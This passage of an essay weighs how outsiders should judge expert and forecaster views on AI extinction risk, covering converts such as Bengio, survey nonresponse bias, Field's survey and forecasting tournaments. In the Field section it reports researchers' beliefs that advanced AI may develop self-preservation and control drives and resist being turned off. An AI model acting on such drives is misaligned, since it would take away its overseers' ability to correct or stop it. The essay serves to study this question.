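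Hinton and Bengio are also not independent witnesses, because both were reacting to the same few models. Bengio credits a talk Hinton gave in Cambridge that May with explaining why AI that matched human intelligence would quickly exceed it.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which began in 2000 under another name, gave up its original aim of speeding up AI. According to Rob Bensinger, who worked there, Eliezer Yudkowsky decided within the first few years that AI would be dangerous, after re-examining his assumption that it would turn out well by default. The people in his social circle were mostly technological optimists. The institute's first big donor, the investor Peter Thiel, stopped giving within a few years because he thought it had become too gloomy. Bensinger's account is not neutral, but neither money nor friends seem to have encouraged the change.

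Yudkowsky's change of mind should count only once, though. People who joined the institute afterward knew what it stood for, so their agreement with him is ordinary self-selection.

Examples of people who became less worried are harder to find. The founders of Mechanize are probably the best known, but two of the three had doubted the more alarming forecasts before they left Epoch AI, so founding the company may not reflect any change of mind.

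### How much a convert's word is worth

An outsider would not have predicted in 2018 that Hinton and Bengio would change their minds, so by Zach Barnett's test of predictability, their change can sway her in a way that another safety researcher's worry cannot. The same would be true if a well-known safety researcher came to think the danger was small.

A painful change of mind is also less likely to be wishful thinking. Bengio had built his career and identity around the idea that his work was good for society, and it hurt to think that work might be destructive. TIME reported that he needed all winter and much of the spring to adjust. In his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* he wrote that he would really like someone to convince him there was no need to worry. He thinks most people in his position will push such thoughts away or look for reassuring arguments. If he is right, some builders have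 stayed calm despite seeing evidence that ought to worry them, and those who changed their minds probably needed strong reasons.

On the other hand, a convert admits to having been wrong. In 2019 an outsider could have cited Bengio's expertise as a reason not to worry, and by his own later account she would have been misled. His new opinion draws on more evidence than the old one, but he says biases probably still affect his thinking. He also writes that his baby grandson is very present in his thoughts. Loving a grandchild is a good reason to care more about a danger, but it should not affect estimates of how large the danger is.

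The way outsiders hear about converts creates a bigger problem. Suppose each of 200 well-known AI researchers has a 10% chance of becoming publicly alarmed over the next few years if the danger is serious, and a 4% chance if it is not. If an outsider picks one researcher in advance and he becomes alarmed, the likelihood ratio is 2.5 in favour of serious danger. If she instead waits to hear about a convert in the news, she is almost certain to hear of one either way, because about 20 researchers would become alarmed if the danger is serious and about 8 if it is not. Hearing of one therefore has a likelihood ratio of almost exactly 1. The total number of converts would be informative, but reporters interview the two or three most famous ones instead of publishing the total.

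Journalists are probably also more likely to report on people who become worried about AI than on people who become less worried. A pioneer who fears his own creation makes a better story than a safety researcher who gradually decides that the danger is small and takes a job at a bank. Headlines can also make a real change sound more dramatic. In May 2023 a BBC headline said Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work, but he says he never told the BBC or anyone else in the media that. An outsider who counts converts from news reports will miss most of the people who became less worried, much as De Cruz missed the philosophers who had left.

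She can avoid some of this by starting from a list that someone drew up for another purpose. The 2018 Turing Award went to Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks, not for their views on extinction. Hinton and Bengio have since become alarmed, but LeCun has not. With the invented rates above, two out of three gives a ratio of about 5.9 in favour of serious danger if each man reached his view independently, and about 2.3 if Hinton and Bengio in effect changed their minds together. Even this list is still slightly biased, since people like to cite these three precisely because two of them changed their minds. She would do better to take everyone who spoke at some large AI conference in 2015 and find out what each of them thinks now.

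Nobody seems to have surveyed both camps about what their members believed before their first job in the field. Researchers could adapt De Cruz's questions with little change, asking what led people to safety or capabilities work, what they thought about the risk beforehand and what has changed since. They would also need to ask people who had left. For most of his career, Bengio would have answered that he wanted to understand intelligence and hardly thought about how anyone might misuse it. If most builders say something similar, self-selection by belief explains little of their calm. In the safety camp, the most informative answers would come from people who joined for another reason, such as an interest in the mathematics, and became worried later, and from people who arrived worried, became less so and stayed.

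## What surveys and forecasts by different groups show

Surveys of AI researchers in general partly avoid the problem of self-selected camps, because the organisers invite people who have published on AI, whatever they think of its dangers. Everyone invited chose to work on AI, but most of them probably gave extinction little thought when they did. Their views may still affect whether they reply.

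### What AI authors say about extinction

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers several times since 2016. For the 2023 survey behind *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, it wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone it could contact who had published in six leading AI venues the year before. About 15% took part. All of them estimated the chance that advanced AI would lead to "extremely bad" outcomes such as human extinction, and each answered one of three more specific questions, about the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at any time, within 100 years, or because people failed to control AI. The median answer was 10% for one of these four questions and 5% for the others. Depending on the question, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more. The median in 2016 was also 5%.

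About 68% of these researchers thought that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of those optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to something as bad as extinction. So about a third of all respondents expected AI to turn out well but also saw a real chance of disaster, which doesn't fit a simple division into a worried camp and a calm one.

The exact figures deserve little weight, because they depend heavily on wording. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same question about every occupation. The questions mean nearly the same thing, but the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

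Estimates of small probabilities may be even more sensitive to how the question is asked. In a 2023 study, Ezra Karger and colleagues gave some people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower than other participants'. Katja Grace, defending the surveys in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, replies that nobody seems to have repeated this result. She adds that someone who thought the risk was tiny would more naturally write 0% or 1% than 5%. That is a fair defence of the claim that many researchers are worried, but it doesn't justify distinguishing 5% from, say, 2%.

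### Who replies

Nonresponse can skew a survey just as self-selection skews a camp. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, says he read the 2023 questions and declined to answer because he thought many of them took the perspective of people who already feared extinction. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part and regretted it because the questions didn't specify how AI would kill everyone. If many researchers who doubt the danger refuse as Dietterich did, the survey will overstate the field's concern.

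Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she generally doesn't answer strangers who ask her to do more work. She suspected that the people who reply are more junior, and an earlier survey supports her. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues report that they wrote to 3,030 researchers in 2019 and 524, or 17%, replied. Those who replied had published less-cited work than those who didn't, and were more likely to work in universities. The surplus of academics may not matter much for estimates of extinction risk, since academics and industry researchers gave AI Impacts the same median. Nobody knows whether eminent researchers who ignore surveys are less worried than junior ones who answer them.

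Nonresponse could change the result substantially. Suppose that 3,000 of 20,000 researchers reply, and 1,200 of those who reply (40%) put the risk at 10% or more. If researchers with this level of worry were three times as likely to reply as the others, then 33% of them replied and 11% of the others did. About 3,640 of the 20,000 researchers would then be this worried, or 18% rather than 40%.

In general, the outsider can divide the observed odds by the ratio of the two response rates. Here the observed odds are 40 to 60, or 0.67. Dividing by 3 gives odds of 0.22, or a share of 18%.

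| How likely worried researchers were to reply, compared with others | True share who are worried, if 40% of respondents are |
|---|---|
| Half as likely | 57% |
| Equally likely | 40% |
| One and a half times as likely | 31% |
| Twice as likely | 25% |
| Three times as likely | 18% |

Without an assumption about who replies, the survey puts only wide bounds on the share of invited people who are worried. The 1,200 worried respondents are 6% of everyone invited, so the true share is at least 6%, and it could be as high as 91% if everyone who ignored the invitation was worried. Narrowing that range depends on how much more or less likely worried people could plausibly be to reply than unworried people.

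Grace thinks it unlikely that concern about AI risk strongly affected who answered her survey. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, and respondents got $50, which gave people with no strong opinion a reason to take part. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the last page, so hardly anyone left when the questions about extinction appeared. Some people may have recognised the organisers and guessed that the survey would ask about risk. But in 2022 Grace sent invitations under different names and logos, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and found no systematic difference in response rates. She says this was not a careful experiment.

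AI Impacts also looked up who had not replied. According to the journal version of the survey paper, most groups replied at similar rates, but women took part at only about two-thirds of the overall rate. If unworried researchers had replied at two-thirds the rate of worried ones, a 40% share of worried respondents would correspond to about 31% of the researchers invited. The gap could be larger, since people's views about AI may affect their willingness to answer questions about it more than their sex does, but a threefold gap would be surprising because the invitation didn't mention danger.

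People in the safety camp are probably keener than most to take part, and a few wrote to check that their colleagues had received an invitation. But there don't seem to be enough of them to explain the results. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Even if all of them had put the risk at 10% or more, removing them would lower the share of respondents who did so only from 40% to 33%.

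There is much less evidence on the opposite problem, that some researchers refuse because they dislike the questions. In 2024 AI Impacts asked tens of thousands of people why they hadn't taken part in the survey, and only 12 replied. Two wanted to avoid the consequences they expected from such research, such as attention going to long-term risks instead of present ones. Grace guesses from this that such objections might account for about 10% of nonrespondents, though she thinks that is unlikely. If they did, and all those people were unworried while the other nonrespondents resembled the respondents, the worried share would fall from 40% to about 37%.

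Her best reply is that respondents who had thought about the subject only a little or very little also gave a median of 5%. They are unlikely to have taken part out of passionate concern about extinction, so it is hard to attribute the headline figure to worried volunteers. But people who have thought little about the risk aren't giving an expert judgement, whether they are worried or calm. The survey is good evidence that concern extends well beyond safety organisations, and much weaker evidence that the risk is about 5%.

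### A larger survey and a different question

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more researchers for *What are AI researchers worried about?* and drew nearly the opposite lesson. In summer 2024 they invited 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online since 2020, without offering payment. They analysed responses from 4,260 people, about 4% of those invited. The 7.6% response rate given in their paper includes everyone who started the survey.

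In this survey, only about 3% of researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry. In an article for Responsible AI UK, Ananya Karanam, a member of the team, took this to suggest that AI researchers are not concerned about the existential threat. That doesn't follow, because the question asked only what worried them most. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will end humanity may still worry more about misinformation, which she sees every day.

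The 3% also depends on how the researchers sorted the answers. They counted "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately from existential risk (3.4%). Combining the three to estimate how many people fear losing control of AI gives up to about 8%, or somewhat less if some answers fell into more than one category. That is still a small minority. Only 10.6% named malicious use, the most common worry.

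The two teams got different answers mostly because they asked different questions. Nonresponse can't explain the difference. If only 3% of the 20,000 people AI Impacts invited had been worried, that would have been 600 people, too few to account for the 1,200 worried responses even if all of them had replied.

O'Donovan and colleagues object to AI Impacts asking researchers for a probability of extinction. They argue that the question treats researchers as having special access to the future, hides how uncertain they are and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. They also mention that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk. AI Impacts, in turn, criticises their survey for its low response rate and for reporting no effort to measure or reduce nonresponse bias. O'Donovan and colleagues themselves assume that people interested in their survey's questions were more likely to reply.

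An open question shows what people think of unprompted, which helps gauge how much the subject occupies the field, but it can't show how likely they think a catastrophe is. Asking for a probability can show that, but it also produces numbers from people who had none in mind.

Beliefs about how far AI will go seem to matter in both surveys. About half of O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people at most intellectual work, was inevitable. These researchers were more likely than those who disagreed to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% compared with 1%), and much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Some of the most worried people and some of the most eager therefore seem to share a belief in powerful AI.

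A third kind of survey question concerns policy. In Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey, 68% of respondents wanted the field to give AI safety more priority, compared with 49% in 2016. But the definition of AI safety had changed between the two surveys, and the new one included making AI more reliable and trustworthy, which few engineers would oppose. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. They may favour this because they fear extinction, unemployment or misuse, so the result can't be converted into a probability of catastrophe.

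### Familiarity and concern

If worried researchers know the arguments better, an outsider might give their opinions more weight. Field tested whether they do by asking experts how familiar they were with ideas from AI safety and from machine learning.

Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, along with about 100 doctoral students and 20 of Field's LinkedIn connections. About 10% (111 people) replied, and Field acknowledges that those already interested in safety may have been more likely to reply. The Cambridge fellowship programme that most of the safety researchers came from also funded the work.

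Their beliefs tended to form two clusters. The first is the view that AI is a controllable tool. On this view, future systems will have no goals of their own, people can always turn them off, and talk of catastrophe is overstated. The second is the view that AI is an uncontrollable agent. On this view, advanced systems will develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. People with the first set of beliefs tended to want AGI sooner.

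These are clusters of beliefs, and the people who hold them don't divide neatly into two groups. Safety researchers strongly disagreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, rating the claim 1.29 out of 5 on average, while people in industry rated it 2.71. But the two groups nearly agreed on whether self-preservation drives will emerge, with safety researchers averaging 3.71 and people in industry 3.36.

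Field's best-known finding concerns instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals favour the same intermediate steps, such as self-preservation. According to the paper's summary, only 21% of experts had heard of it. In the detailed results, 21% knew the idea well or fairly well, 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it, and the rest knew a little. So more than 21% had heard of it, but most knew next to nothing about it.

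A vocabulary test partly measures who has read a particular group's papers, because people can know an idea without knowing its name. About 51% of respondents agreed that self-preservation drives would emerge in advanced AI, so many must have accepted something close to instrumental convergence without recognising the term. Specialists can also be unfamiliar with terms from their own discipline. Field found that 41% had at most heard of Markov random fields, a standard tool in machine learning.

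Respondents who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which means familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief.

Field suggests that unfamiliarity causes scepticism, in which case more study would produce more concern. But people who were already concerned may have been more likely to study the question. This may also be true of the AI Impacts respondents who had thought a lot about it.

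The small group of safety researchers might explain the correlation by themselves. They made up about 9% of the sample, and their average rating of the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated was about 1.7 points lower than everyone else's. Suppose they averaged 3.5 on Field's familiarity scale, which runs from 0 to 4, while everyone else averaged 1.1. These averages are guesses, but they fit the published percentages. Suppose also that within each group, knowledge of the idea had nothing to do with worry. Taking the spread of familiarity as about 1.3 points and using the published spread of 1.19 for the belief, the correlation across the whole sample would be about

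−(0.09 × 0.91 × 2.4 × 1.7) / (1.3 × 1.19) ≈ −0.22.

That is almost exactly what Field found. The result could therefore reflect only that safety researchers are worried and know the terms used in their work. Repeating the calculation without safety researchers would show whether other experts who are more familiar with the terms are also more worried.

One part of the survey could test whether reading causes concern, because Field assigned the texts at random. Some participants read a passage by Stuart Russell on the danger of AI with the wrong goals. Others read a warning about technology by Bill Joy, a vivid account of near-future AI by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or, for comparison, a magazine article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but the texts had similar effects, and the changes were small enough that they could have been due to chance.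 This counts against the view that hearing the argument would change sceptics' minds. It is only weak evidence about the effect of serious study, since only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each text, and none spent more than a few minutes on it.

A better test would randomly assign some researchers to a long course covering both the case for danger and the best criticism of it, assign others to a course on something else, and compare the two groups. Until someone does this, outsiders shouldn't treat familiarity with the arguments as proof that the worried experts are right, or as merely a result of their worry.

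### Specialists and general forecasters

Forecasting tournaments offer another comparison, because specialists in a danger and non-specialists answer the same questions. General forecasters are also self-selected, but mostly by an interest in prediction rather than a view about AI. Superforecasters are the forecasters with the best records at predicting events such as elections and wars.

*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Over four months, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts about catastrophes. They deliberated in four stages so that specialists and generalists could hear each other's reasons.

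Karger and colleagues reported that the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Discussing the question hardly narrowed the gap, although participants had incentives to persuade each other.

Unfamiliarity with the other side's arguments does not seem to fully explain the gap between superforecasters and specialists. Months of discussion should have raised the superforecasters' estimates if they were calm only because they had never heard the arguments for danger, and lowered the specialists' estimates if they were worried only because nobody had challenged them. The remaining gap could come from deeper differences, such as how far someone trusts a long argument about a situation that has never occurred. Specialists who trust such arguments may have entered the field for that reason, and forecasters who learned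 by predicting elections may be too quick to assume that the future will resemble the past.

Both estimates are also far below the 80% or more that some people in the safety camp give. An outsider who discounts the specialists' 3% because they chose to work in the field is deciding between a small risk and a very small one. That difference still matters a great deal when the risk is extinction, because the gap between 3% and 0.38% is about 210 million expected deaths in a population of 8 billion.

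The newer project described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) avoids the limits of a single tournament by surveying computer scientists, economists, other experts and members of the public every month about AI's abilities, adoption and effects. Outsiders can check who was right on many of the questions within a year or two. Unlike a survey with new respondents each year, a panel that answers repeated questions can also show whether people change their minds.

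### A discount that events have tested

Most proposed discounts for self-selection cannot be tested, because nobody knows the true risk of extinction. AI Impacts proposed a similar discount for forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive, and events since then have begun to show whether it was right.

AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that people who expect rapid progress in AI are more likely to become AI researchers, and those who think human-level AI is close are more likely to work on AGI. Their forecasts should then be too early, for reasons unrelated to their expertise. In a collection of past predictions, the median AGI researcher expected human-level AI about two decades sooner than the median AI researcher outside that subfield. AI researchers in turn expected it sooner than other people did, though the samples were small. AI Impacts concluded that the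 bias was probably no larger than these gaps, so expert forecasts were likely to be too early by something on the order of decades.

AI Impacts acknowledged that the gaps might exist because AGI researchers knew something others didn't. But it thought the smaller, more selected group probably accounted for most of the error. An outsider who followed its advice would have added years to the specialists' forecasts.

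In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored a range of recent forecasts, including his own. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. If they said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18.

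| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, more optimistic than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
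| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a long-standing open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (AI researchers, median) | Hundreds solved by October 2026 |

The last forecast comes from AI Impacts' next survey, in December 2024, which over 1,000 researchers answered. They forecast 2054 for a question that gave the Millennium Prize problems as an example. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of these in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. An outsider who assumed that AI researchers were two decades too optimistic would have changed their forecast to 2074, which is even less accurate.

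AI Impacts seems to have been right that the groups differ in the way we would expect from self-selection. The public expected the slowest progress, AI experts expected faster progress, and the people running AI companies expected the fastest. But the company leaders' forecasts came closest to the truth, so adjusting them towards average opinion would have made them less accurate. People may have joined these companies partly because they noticed before most others how quickly AI was improving, which would also have made them better forecasters.

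The test is incomplete because AI Impacts was writing about when human-level AI would arrive, which is harder to predict than a test score. Its data also came from AGI researchers of an earlier period, some of whom may well have predicted dates that were far too early.

Todd's scoring also covers only 18 months, and the forecasts are correlated. If AI as a whole improves faster than expected, forecasts about maths, programming and revenue will all be too low. Todd had argued in March 2025 for a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so he has some stake in the conclusion, although he was hard on his own mistakes.

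Other reviews have rated forecasters more favorably. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged the predictions of the 352 researchers in the first AI Impacts survey to be about right overall. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts for several tests were mostly good. Respondents expected a score of 40% on FrontierMath and the result was 40.7%, though they underestimated progress on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, by 20 percentage points. Forecasters have not always underestimated the pace of progress, but none of these reviews found that experts had expected advances decades too early.

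### Why speed does not settle danger

People who were right about the speed of AI progress when most were wrong deserve some credit for their insight into AI. Their record isn't enough to conclude that they are probably right about danger too, but anyone who dismissed the risk because they thought powerful AI was a century away should reconsider.

How much an outsider should change her estimate of the risk of catastrophe depends on what she based it on. Suppose she thought there was a 50% chance of AGI within ten years, a 10% chance of catastrophe if it came that soon, and a 2% chance if it came later. Her overall estimate was 6%. If the recent record persuades her that AGI within ten years is 90% likely, her estimate rises to 9.2%, and even certainty would raise it only to 10%. To go higher, she would need a reason to think that fast progress is more dangerous than she had assumed, and test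 scores alone can't provide one.

The forecasting record does not favour either camp. The company leaders who forecast best include people who warn of extinction and people who are building AI as fast as they can. In Field's survey, safety researchers were more inclined than people in industry to think that existing machine learning could produce AGI, with average ratings of 3.57 and 2.29 out of 5. The two camps can agree about how fast AI will advance and still disagree about whether a very capable AI would turn against people, or whether anyone could stop it.

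Superforecasters have underestimated AI progress, which is a reason to give less weight to their low estimates of extinction risk, but only to the extent that those estimates assumed slow progress. Tournament organisers could test this by asking them how likely extinction would be if AGI arrived by 2030. If they still gave well under 1%, their underestimate of AI progress would explain little of why their risk estimates are low.

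Forecasters can be wrong about how fast AI improves and still be right about its effects on the world. Todd notes that he and most others expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now, and there have been none. They were right about this even though they badly underestimated the technology. Extinction is also a question about AI's effects, which depend on how people use and control AI as well as on how well it does in tests.
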